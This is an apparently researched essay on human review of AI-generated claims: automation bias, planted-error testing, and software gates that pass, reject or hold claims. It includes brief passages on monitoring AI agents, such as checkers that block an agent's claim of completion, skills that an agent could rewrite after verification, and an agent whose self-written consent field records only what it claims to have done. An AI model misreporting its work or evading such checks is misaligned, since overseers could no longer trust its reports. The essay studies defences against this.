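These experiments include a far higher proportion of wrong answers than most reviewers would see at work. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used the software's real mistakes in a trial of AI support for pathologists who diagnose lung tissue.

| Who checked the machine | Wrong machine answers |
|---|---|
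| Teachers marking an exercise | 1 of 1 |
| Online workers checking emissions figures | 4 of 7 |
| Physicians in the group with planted errors | 3 of 6 |
| Radiologists rating mammograms | 12 of 40 |
| Pathologists examining lung tissue | 120 of 5,264 |

The pathologists' software was wrong in 2.3% of readings. With its help they turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones. Even if the software had misled them in all 120 of the other cases, and they would have got every one of those right alone, they would have lost only a quarter as many correct diagnoses as they gained. Patients can therefore be better off overall with a machine's help, even if automation bias is severe in the cases where the machine is wrong.

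Rare errors are harder to catch. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when few of the images contain one. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It happens partly because people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

The second habit is partly sensible because it can reduce total mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false, the reviewer from the first example, who catches 60% of false claims and rejects 3% of true ones, makes about 34 mistakes, 30 of which are rejections of true claims. If she demands more evidence until she rejects only 1% of true claims, her catch rate falls to about 42% on the bell-curve model of suspicion, and she makes about 16 mistakes. Her colleagues will probably find her easier to work with, but she stops about four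 false claims instead of six.

A more accurate machine can therefore lower the reviewer's catch rate, which undoes some of the benefit. Suppose the machine's false claims fall from 50 in 1,000 to 30. If the reviewer still catches 60% of them, 12 get through instead of 20. If the catch rate drops to one third, 20 get through, as before. Below one third, more errors get through than with the less accurate machine. A very large improvement can't have this effect, because if only 10 claims in 1,000 are false, at most 10 can get through even if the reviewer catches none.

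Invented references are an extreme case of a rare error. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about one biomedical paper in 277 contained an invented reference early in 2026. If each paper has 40 references and each affected paper has one fake, a checker would meet a fake about once in 11,000 references. A person is unlikely to stay alert through that many correct ones, so it is better to have software search for the references and people check those it cannot find.

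### Planted errors

Airports face the same problem, since very few passengers carry a bomb. They use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts pictures of guns, knives and explosives into the X-ray images of real luggage, so screeners see more targets than passengers really carry. The software tells screeners straight away when they have reported an artificial threat or missed one.

A *seeded error* is a known false claim that somebody places in the queue at any human gate to test whether reviewers catch it. Seeded errors are mainly useful for measurement, because whoever planted them can count the misses. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading such checks through a task and adapting the rest of the task to the results.

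Seeding may also change how reviewers behave. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues got people to miss fewer rare targets by giving them short bursts of searches with many targets and feedback on each answer. If this works by lowering the threshold for suspicion, it would also lead reviewers to reject more true claims. In the example above, a reviewer whom seeding returned to her old threshold would stop about two more of the ten false claims that were not seeded and reject about 20 more true ones. Feedback that teaches her to recognise a kind of error would avoid those extra rejections.

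The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Beck's workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers but missed more than two-thirds of the errors that depended on the accounting rules, so a test with only mistyped numbers would have measured a catch rate of 82%. The easiest errors to plant are the kinds reviewers already catch. It is better to plant new versions of false claims that once got through a gate and were discovered later.

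Estimating a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. A small office could therefore measure its reviewers as a group but would struggle to rank them individually. Somebody must also remove every planted error that a reviewer accepts before the next person in the chain relies on it. An airport screen can do this immediately, but a planted citation in a legal brief could reach a judge.

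### Judging first

Reviewers can form their own opinion before they see the machine's claim, as radiologists did in the German screening study. The drawback is that someone has to do the work without help.

In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice on changing the ingredients of a meal. In one, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an organisation that lets reviewers choose their own software may find that they don't choose these designs.

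A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw an AI's opinion before forming their own with doctors who saw it afterwards. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. The result favours giving doctors the AI's opinion but does not settle when they should see it, which depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether doctors would notice its errors.

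### Explanations, sources and warnings

Showing reviewers the machine's reasons had disappointing results in two studies that *AI Consilium* cites. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the harm. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Reviewers can take a plausible explanation as another sign that the machine is competent.

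Explanations help people more when they make the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with mazes and an AI that suggested the exit. In hard mazes, where tracing the route unaided took effort, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the explanation let them check the route easily. In easy mazes, where they could already check the answer, the explanation made little difference. This is consistent with *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports that users in medicine defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

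Sources can make checking easier in the same way, but only if the reviewer opens them. Li and colleagues point out that a reference to a nonexistent article can look identical to a real one, so reviewers can tell them apart only by searching the literature.

A real source may still fail to support the claim. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models in which the evidence supported only 60% to 65% of what they wrote. A row of links would make all of those statements look equally well founded. A link that opens at the relevant passage would help the reviewer more, because comparing the claim with the passage then takes seconds instead of minutes.

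A system can also show people how reliable its advice is likely to be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI, similar in design to the earlier trial in Pakistan. Each physician evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence score marked red, amber or green. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

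That is the most encouraging result among these remedies, but two features of the design probably helped. First, the light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a display of ChatGPT's own confidence. Second, the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light could then be green. The physicians also received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one worked.

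Beck and colleagues propose a change that takes fewer resources, which is to have one person flag errors and another correct them. The first person would then save no work by accepting a doubtful claim. They did not test this arrangement, but it follows directly from how the extra typing affected their workers.

### When two do worse than one

A reviewer who catches some of a machine's errors may still not improve on the machine alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

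The pattern reversed when the people were better than the AI on their own: those pairs gained, while pairs in which the AI was better lost. Pairs also tended to gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, although relatively few of the experiments concerned creative work. The losses were in tasks that required a decision between options, and checking claims is a task of this kind.

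A reviewer increases the number of errors if she spoils more correct answers than she repairs wrong ones. Suppose software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If a reviewer repairs 45 of those answers but spoils 60 of the 900 correct ones, the number of errors rises to 115. It gets harder for a reviewer to reduce errors as the software improves. If the software is wrong in only 20 cases and she repairs half of them, she cancels that gain by spoiling 10 of the 980 correct answers.

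People can trust good advice too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although the same shadow on an image can mislead both. Background information about the patient did help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, most cases are best given to either a person or the AI alone.

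This need not contradict Dratsch's result, because the same person can make both mistakes. A radiologist may dismiss correct advice about a finding she feels sure of and accept wrong advice where she has no firm opinion. Telling her to trust the software less would then lead her to dismiss more correct advice, and telling her to trust it more would lead her to accept more wrong advice.

Letting the AI handle some cases alone is also different from removing a gate. Most of these experiments score a final answer, so a reviewer who rejects a correct answer must replace it with a wrong one. At a gate, the reviewer can place a hold instead. Delaying a true claim does much less damage in many chains than letting a false one through.

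## Published designs for software that grades and holds claims

Several software designs from 2026 let a program pass a claim, stop it or hold it for a person to decide. They differ in what the program checks, what it may decide alone and when it refers a claim to a person. Most are described in preprints, and their tests mainly measured the software, not the people who would have to decide the held claims.

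### Accept, reject or abstain

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the figures that AI agents report about companies' accounts. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as searches and databases. The paper begins with 190 wrong answers from a collection of agents' financial analyses, which a language model classified by cause. The model attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two to faulty arithmetic or accounting. One agent reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. The agent had used the wrong table, so repeating its calculation would have reproduced the error.

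The software therefore checks where the numbers came from as well as what the agent did with them.

1. A language model turns the question, the evidence and the agent's working into a structured record, with a word-for-word quotation to support each number.
2. A program discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence or does not contain the number.
3. Fixed rules decide which of five checks apply. These cover whether the sources were public by the relevant date, whether they contain the numbers, whether the numbers are comparable, whether the calculation is right and whether the agent used the right formula.
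4. The program accepts the claim if every applicable check passes and rejects it if any check proves a violation. Otherwise it abstains, which amounts to a hold.

Only an authoritative check can reject a claim. One such check tests whether the figures a company filed, the prescribed formula and the agent's answer can all be true together. If the only objection comes from another language model, the software abstains. It also abstains when evidence is missing, because a missing source does not prove a number is wrong.

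Guan and colleagues tested the software on 357 answers, 190 of them wrong, and compared it with a language model asked to judge the same answers.

| | Language model as judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 190 | 21 of 190 |
| Correct answers rejected | 12 of 167 | 65 of 167 |
| Residual error | 43.6% | 23.3% |

FinVerify let through far fewer wrong answers, but about a third of its 200 rejections were of correct ones. It is meant to reject an answer only on proof, and its checks are exact, but a language model prepares their inputs. If the model assigns a figure to the wrong year, the program will "prove" a violation that does not exist. In this test, a language model also listed the facts each answer should contain, and the software could reject an answer for leaving one out. Guan and colleagues did not measure how many false rejections came from either source.

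An office that used FinVerify as it stands would do better to hold the rejected claims for human review, along with the 67 answers on which it abstained. A person would then have to examine 267 of the 357 answers, and 98 of those 267 would be correct. The result may also overstate the design's performance, because the five checks came from a study of the same 190 wrong answers.

The software did much better where it had an authoritative source for nearly every answer. In a set of 600 answers about subtotals in company accounts, that source was the figures each company had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The software accepted one of 96 wrong numerical answers and rejected 17 correct ones. The language model judge rejected 247 correct answers in the same set, but it did not have access to the full filings, so the gap overstates the design's advantage.

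### What a hold should record

A reviewer who receives a held claim needs to know why it was held. In *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, Krausz (2026) proposes a signed record that an agent would need before acting on a factual claim. The record gives one of four results: verified, contradicted, indeterminate or not evaluated. An indeterminate result must include a reason, either that the sources conflict or that the check found nothing. If the checking tool broke down, the record must show an instrument failure so that nobody mistakes it for a finding about the claim.

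In one of the draft's examples, two people tested the same web server over the same nineteen days. One sent requests at a high rate and recorded 3,008 refusals, each with the code for "too many requests". The other sent one request a day and recorded none. The first tester's request rate caused the refusals, but a report could easily have counted them as server faults. A category for instrument failure would also have helped the American officers who, in June 1980, knew that their screens were wrong but called a conference meant for a possible attack.

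Under this proposal, the agent may act only on a clear result and must stop if the result is ambiguous, which engineers call *failing closed*. The record can also include a digital fingerprint of each source, so later readers can confirm which version the checker used. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual submission that the organisation has not endorsed, and it expires in April 2027. One developer reports that his software passed five test cases, but Krausz has not repeated the test.

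Failing closed can also produce more holds than people can examine. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which one agent may propose that a task is complete, and a separate checker decides whether to accept this. The checker can read the work but cannot change it, and it blocks unclear cases. It recorded success in 1,791 of 1,800 checks with a known outcome (99.5%), but this figure does not measure whether the tasks were done properly, and only 17 of the recorded events came from real production use.

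A second checker ran in the background and could not stop work. It would have blocked 518 cases, only two of which needed blocking. A person reviewing those holds would have seen 258 false alarms for each real problem and, as the experiments on rare errors suggest, would probably have missed some of the real problems. Nguyen and Tran left this checker in an advisory role.

### A reference with different errors

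FinVerify's good results with filed accounts depended on a reference that the language model had not written. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) builds on this idea with a six-level scale that classifies any method of checking a language model's output by where the reference comes from and what passing the check establishes.

| Level | What the check relies on | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
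| L0 | The word of a language model | Nothing |
| L1 | Rules taken from the problem, such as a required format | The answer follows the rule |
| L2 | An independent reference, such as a measurement or a known answer | The proposed answer is correct |
| L3 | A formal system that covers one property | The answer is correct and nothing is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A formal system that covers a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
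| L5 | A system that covers every possible claim | Impossible to achieve |

Yin does not count a second language model as an independent reference, because it is likely to share the first model's errors. Approval by other models therefore belongs at L0, however many agree.

That rule is sensible for proof but would be too strict for deciding what to show a reviewer. In the trial with the red, amber and green lights, ratings from three other language models helped physicians reason better about advice with planted errors. It can make sense to hold a claim when models disagree about it, even if their agreement is a poor reason to accept it.

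An L3 check can catch omissions that an L2 check misses. In one of Yin's tests, a problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, and the language model gave only 2. A program put 2 into the equation, found that it worked and passed the answer. It missed the 0 because it tested only the number it was given. To find the omission, the program had to solve the equation itself and compare the complete set of solutions with the answer. A literature review that omits a relevant study has the same kind of fault, even if every study it cites checks out. But there is no equation to solve for the missing study, and Yin argues that questions about the open world can never rise above L2.

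A higher level does not make a system more accurate. Yin built a system that split mathematical problems into parts, checked the parts with conventional software and combined the results. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while a language model alone solved all 20 each time. The checks were sound, but the system's language model often supplied the wrong parts to check.

The scale also needs an independent test. Several language models used it to classify about 50 checking methods and agreed well with one another, scoring 0.77 to 0.84 on *kappa*, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with Yin's classification was only 0.43 to 0.55. Yin acknowledges that agreement among models does not show that the scale is valid, and no person other than Yin has tried it.

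Some gates check only whether a claim has a reference, much as the officials who went through Deloitte's footnotes noted whether each source existed. *CANONIC* (Hadley, 2026) describes software that admits a claim to a collection of documents if its terms are defined, it cites an entry in a permanent record, and the entry falls within a stated period. A dishonest or careless writer can satisfy all three conditions by putting an invented finding into the record and citing it. Hadley tested his system and found that passing the gates was unrelated to whether a claim was true. He now presents it as a way to trace who claimed what and on what basis, and leaves experts to judge whether the claims are true.

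### When the software must ask a person

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) covers the actions an agent takes using a *skill*, a package of instructions and scripts that it loads to do a particular job. A digital signature shows who endorsed a skill but not how it will behave. If the software asks a person to approve every irreversible action, such as a payment or an email, the person will soon approve everything without reading it. The design therefore bases the number of requests on how thoroughly somebody has verified the skill.

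| Level | Evidence about the skill | When the software asks before an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted person has examined it and vouches for its list of permitted actions | Only if the action is not on the list |
| Tested | It has also passed a trial with agents that were told to cause damage | As for declared |
| Formal | A program has checked a proof that it stays within its list | As for declared |

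The organisation that runs the agent sets these levels before the software starts, and the software cannot raise them while the agent is running. The agent cannot edit a skill without approval, and any approved change produces a new skill that somebody has to verify. Otherwise an agent could load a harmless skill and rewrite it after verification.

The table shows a weakness in the design. Requests fall only at the step from unverified to declared, which depends on one person's word. The next two levels need much stronger evidence but remove no further requests. At the tested level, the software adds a safeguard by comparing its log with what actually changed and stopping if they differ. An organisation could make better use of the levels by, for instance, keeping a person in charge of payments until a skill has passed the trial. Metere also contradicts himself about actions that are not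 on the list, saying in one passage that the software refuses them and in another that it may ask a person.

Metere ran 27,000 simulations to test the comparison between the log and the real changes. The comparison detected every planted fault, such as an action that bypassed the gate or changed the wrong file, and raised no false alarms. Full detection was expected, because the planted faults were of the four kinds that such a comparison must catch by definition. An agent with permission to edit a file could still write something false in it and pass, because the check records which file changed but not whether the new content is right.

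The software approved every irreversible action in these runs automatically, so the runs provide no evidence for the main argument for the design, that people look more carefully when they receive fewer requests. Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration. He based the proposal on software made by his company, Enclawed.

### Who sorts the claims

A graded regime depends on its rule for sorting claims, and when claims arrive too fast for people to sort, an obvious solution is to let a language model do it. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) examined whether models can tell which rules a program can check. For example, if a rule requires a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can compare the dates, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is "material".

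The two possible sorting errors have very different consequences. If a model sends the date to a reviewer, the firm wastes a little effort. If it sends the question of materiality to a program, the program may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and no reviewer will notice because the claim never reaches one.

Rhodes split rules from six collections into 832 conditions and had four models from three companies label each one as checkable by a program or needing judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. On conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

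A model's caution depends on the text, so an organisation cannot solve this by choosing the most cautious model. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly labelled as checkable only 1% of the conditions that needed judgement in the regulations, but 71% of those in the rules for an AI agent that handles credit. Those rules often name a database field, such as one that records a customer's consent, so they look like simple lookups. But the agent fills in the consent field itself, so reading it shows only what the agent claims to have done.

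Two of the models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, with error rates of 41% on the regulations and 92% on the agent's rules. The 92% figure is based on only 24 conditions that needed judgement, all from one company's agent, so its exact size means little. For the regulations, a language model also supplied the answers that Rhodes treated as correct. The models agreed with one another about as poorly on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted without seeing the models' labels.

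Rhodes next kept only the conditions that all four models labelled checkable. In the regulations, 97% of these were in fact checkable. The models tended to err in opposite directions there, so when one mislabelled a condition, another usually labelled it differently. In the agent's rules, the models made the same mistakes, and seven of the 41 conditions they agreed on needed judgement. Yin warned about this effect of shared errors.

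More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often, but they were right on only 58% of the conditions where they newly agreed. Labelling all of those conditions "checkable" would have been right for 75%.

As a remedy, Rhodes proposes to test the check instead of trusting the label. After the models have nominated a condition, software writes a small program to check it and admits the condition only if that program passes four tests:

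- It does more than hand the whole question back to a language model.
- It reads only data that the agent cannot write.
- Its result changes when the relevant data change.
- Its result stays the same when somebody rewords the record without changing the meaning.

Any condition that fails goes to a judge. In the trial on the agent's 73 conditions, this procedure admitted 20 as checkable, but three of those needed judgement. Its labels were right 85% of the time, compared with 83% for agreement among the models. It found only 17 of the 49 checkable conditions, half as many as agreement did, and Rhodes reports that it missed its target. The second test is still worth adopting separately, since it would exclude the consent field however the models labelled it.

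It seems better for people to sort the rules in advance. Rhodes considers manual sorting impractical at the moment an agent acts, but also argues that whether a program can check a rule depends on the rule and not on the case. A person would therefore need to sort each rule only once. At five minutes each, the credit agent's 73 conditions would take about six hours, and 3,000 conditions would take about 250, which is a manageable amount of work for a bank. Sorting in advance is harder to apply when the claims are free text, because a person or program must still decide which rule applies to each new sentence.

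### Formal proof and the statement it proves

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from a short list of basic assumptions called axioms. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because Lean rejects any proof that contains a mistake. This is the strongest mechanical check available, and it confirms an argument the way a working demonstration confirms a software bug.

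Lean checks only what it receives, and somebody must first translate the mathematician's sentence into the formal language. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates a paper's claim, its formal version and the tool's verdict. The verdict is reliable for the formal version but does not show that the formal version means the same as the claim.

They cite mistranslations documented by Bastounis and colleagues. A Lean version of a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, referred to *m* + 5 derivatives where the original had *m* + 4. In another example, "odd" became "prime", so a theorem about all odd numbers would be proved only for primes, which leaves out numbers such as 9 and 15. Lean would still accept the proof.

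A software convention can also change a theorem's meaning. The *infimum* of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, and Lean gives the empty set an infimum of 0. Suppose a theorem concerns the earliest time at which a fluid's speed becomes infinite. If that never happens, there is no such time, but the formal version may use time 0 without warning.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, or always detect when a translation is unfaithful. This worst-case result gives no error rate for ordinary mathematics. They report, however, that many statements were wrong in a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning.

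The problem became more pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts. Eigner and colleagues count 719 in 372 families. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a Lean version and 216 do not. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to check a proof by reading it and two hours to compare a formal statement and its definitions with the theorem in the manuscript. The 156 results would take about 310 hours instead of 6,240, but the other 216 would still take 8,640. Formal proof therefore saves most of the reading for results that have a Lean version, but only an expert who understands the theorem can compare it with the formal statement.

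Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for this remaining part. It begins with a fixed list of claims, so that nobody can replace a difficult claim with an easier one. Several tools, including Lean, then check each claim. For each tool, the AI writes a new formal version from the original wording, then translates it literally back into a sentence that a person can compare with the claim. An audit looks for differences and may change one assumption in the formal version and rerun the check. If the proof still passes although that assumption should matter, the proof never used it.

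The researcher makes decisions at four points:

- Before the run, the researcher states the claims and how to read any wording that could be misunderstood.
- After the tools have finished, the researcher reviews how the software interpreted ambiguous claims.
- After the audit, the researcher decides whether to retry, accept, amend or abandon each claim with an unresolved difference.
- At the end, the researcher accepts or rejects the verdicts and decides what to change in the paper.

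A small example shows why the second decision needs a person. The claim was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The exact value is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the software tested two readings. Lean disproved the claim that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37, but only the claim's author could say which reading was meant.

The example covered two claims and stopped before the audit. Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mistranslations the procedure finds or how much researcher time it takes.

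Eigner and colleagues also admit that a claim that every tool misreads in the same way will look clean. This could easily happen in their setup, because one AI writes the versions for all the tools. The procedure directs people towards claims on which the tools disagree and away from those that every tool has proved, so a shared misreading would receive the least attention. The researchers suggest that a person or a different model repeat the audit on a sample, but the sample would have to be large to find a rare error. If two of 100 clean claims were misread, a reviewer who checked ten at random would have a 19% chance of including at least one of them, and checking 30 would raise the chance to only 51%.

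## Designing a regime: what the cases share, and a worked example

An office that rechecks a sample of its apparently clean claims, as Eigner and colleagues suggest, must decide how large to make the sample and which claims need more than occasional checks. The regimes in the table settled such questions in different ways, mostly without calculation. The last row comes from American health insurance, where doctors at Cigna signed denials that software had prepared, according to a 2023 ProPublica investigation.

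| Case | Claim | Sorting rule | Who checks | Independent evidence | Are misses measured? | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report, 2025 | This source exists and supports the text | Kind of task | The firm's staff, then officials | Library catalogues and court records, not consulted in time | No | Invented sources reached publication |
| Missile warning, 1979–80 | Missiles are on their way | Seriousness of the threat | Duty officers, then senior officers | Satellites and radars | No, because no attack came | Crews and aircraft responded to false data |
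| Breast screening, MASAI | This woman's risk is low or high | Software's risk score | One or two radiologists | None during the reading | Yes, through later diagnoses | It met its goal, but overdiagnosis is unresolved |
| Face recognition, Detroit, 2020 | This may be the thief | None in practice | Analyst, supervisor, detective, witness | Alibi and phone records, not checked | No | Police arrested the wrong man |
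| Court filings | This case supports the argument | None in most firms | The lawyer who signs | Published opinions, often unopened | Only if a judge or opponent notices | Invented law reached judges |
| Vulnerability reports | This bug is dangerous | Severity rating | Outside firms, then maintainers | Running the program | Barely, for low-rated findings | Reports outran reviewers |
| Cigna's denials, 2022 | This test was not medically necessary | List of accepted tests for each diagnosis | Company doctors | The patient's file, reportedly unopened | Only if the patient appeals | Doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial |

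In four of the seven cases, the people at the gate had access to evidence that would have exposed a false claim but did not look at it. Only the Swedish trial counted its misses systematically.

### Seven properties of an effective gate

The cases point to seven properties. Most of them also have a case that counts against them or limits them.

1. Somebody has tested the sorting rule on outcomes. The Swedish researchers did this by counting the cancers that appeared after a normal reading. By contrast, reviewers have examined few of the findings that Anthropic's model rated low.
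2. The reviewer can test the evidence without the machine. A curl maintainer can run a demonstration of a flaw. But access is not enough, since any partner at Goldberg Segalla could have looked up *Mack v. Anderson*.
3. The evidence has different causes of error from the claim. Radars could contradict satellites, whereas the Detroit line-up repeated the resemblance that had produced the match. Breast screening is a partial exception, because a second radiologist reads the same image and still finds some cancers that the first one missed.
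4. The reviewer has enough time. The Michigan supervisor approved the Williams match within four minutes. How much is enough depends on the task, and American officers needed less than six minutes to dismiss the alarm of November 1979.
5. The reviewer can stop the chain, and a claim waits unless somebody passes it. Deloitte's timetable had no room for a hold. In missile warning, waiting could itself have been disastrous.
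6. A label with the claim's status travels with it. The statement that Christopher Gatlin "has been identified" concealed how weak the identification was. In the Williams case the bold warning did reach the detective, who sought an arrest anyway.
7. Somebody measures the gate itself. Many police departments had a rule against arrests based only on a match, and reporters had to find out that officers were breaking it. Measurement has its own risks, though, as the test scenario on NORAD's live screens showed.

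### Accuracy on average and accuracy on the task

A sorting rule can fail if it relies on a model's average accuracy. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested four language models on work from regulated firms. One model was right 92.7% of the time across all tasks but only 31.9% on reconciliation (checking whether financial records agree). A firm that sorted by overall accuracy would have let those reconciliations through with little checking.

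Sorting claims by the machine's stated confidence has another weakness. *BatteryLake* (2026), a battery-aging data project, accepts confident readings automatically and sends the rest to a person. It estimates the remaining error by multiplying the share accepted automatically by the error rate in that share. If software accepts 80% of claims and 1% of those are false, then 0.8% of all claims are errors that were accepted automatically.

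That formula assumes that reviewers are always right. If 5% of all claims are false, the 20% that go to a person must have an error rate of 21%. A reviewer who catches 60% of those false claims lets through another 1.7% of all claims. This brings the remaining errors to about 2.5% of all claims, three times the estimate.

Software can still be useful for a first sort if people also review cases it does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food assistance payments in 27 American jurisdictions. It compared ordinary risk-based reviews alone with the same kind of reviews combined with checks of AI flags. If ordinary reviews succeeded 80% of the time, both approaches brought every jurisdiction's error rate below the target, but ordinary reviews alone cost a median of 2.8 times as much. At 90% success, the ratio was 2.5. No agency has yet confirmed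 these savings in practice, and they depend on assumptions about what the AI can detect and how long a flag takes to check.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX system checked whether each claimed test or procedure was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a doctor for denial. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files.

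Company records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022. Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per file, they would have spent 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures, which former doctors said were total denials.

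One of the denials concerned a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When the patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Appeals would reveal few errors of this kind, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. ProPublica later reported figures for a different group, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans who had sought approval before treatment. They appealed about one in five denials and won about 80% of those appeals, so appeals overturned about 16% of all denials in this group. If members had appealed only 5% of denials and won at the same rate, appeals would have overturned 4%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the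 80% rate can't be applied to all denials.

According to The Hospitalist, two plan members sued Cigna in California, arguing that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review the state requires. The Arizona Legislature has since passed *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026 and requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

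An earlier draft from the Arizona Legislature would have banned the use of AI to deny such claims. The enacted law does not mention AI, so it covers a simple list like PXDX as well as a language model. Software may still prepare the recommendation. The Arizona Medical Association had proposed the law, and its *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents it as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker.

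The law gives the reviewer a duty but sets no minimum review time and does not require anyone to recheck a sample of denials. Records may not make up for these omissions. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the company CureIS Healthcare, argues that most health plans can show that somebody looked at a past decision, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation that the person saw.

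*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found repeated warnings about "ceremonial" review. Reviewers tend to slip into it when they are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. Most of the tests of human oversight in these studies were simulations, so the size of the problem in real workplaces is uncertain.

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that the catch rate can depend directly on effort. One language model checked another's drafts about company accounts, and the researchers limited how many lines of the accounts the checking model could look up.

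| Lines the reviewer could look up | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 (every line) | 100% |

In a related test, the reviewer corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it had looked up a line that exposed the mistake. It missed the mistake only when it had not looked up such a line. A human reviewer would also tire and misread, so these figures are better evidence of the value of looking up lines than of how often people would catch mistakes.

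### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to decide which claims deserve a reviewer's time. It uses six quantities, whose letters replace those in the earlier formula for residual error:

- *p* is the chance that the claim is false.
- *s* is the catch rate.
- *L* is the loss if somebody acts on a false claim.
- *c* is the cost of checking.
- *f* is the false rejection rate.
- *R* is the cost of rejecting a true claim.

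Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fR*, because the office pays for the check, still loses money on the false claims that get through, and bears the cost of wrong rejections. The check is worthwhile when

*p* · *s* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *R*.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar rule for sending uncertain readings of invoices and bank statements to a person.

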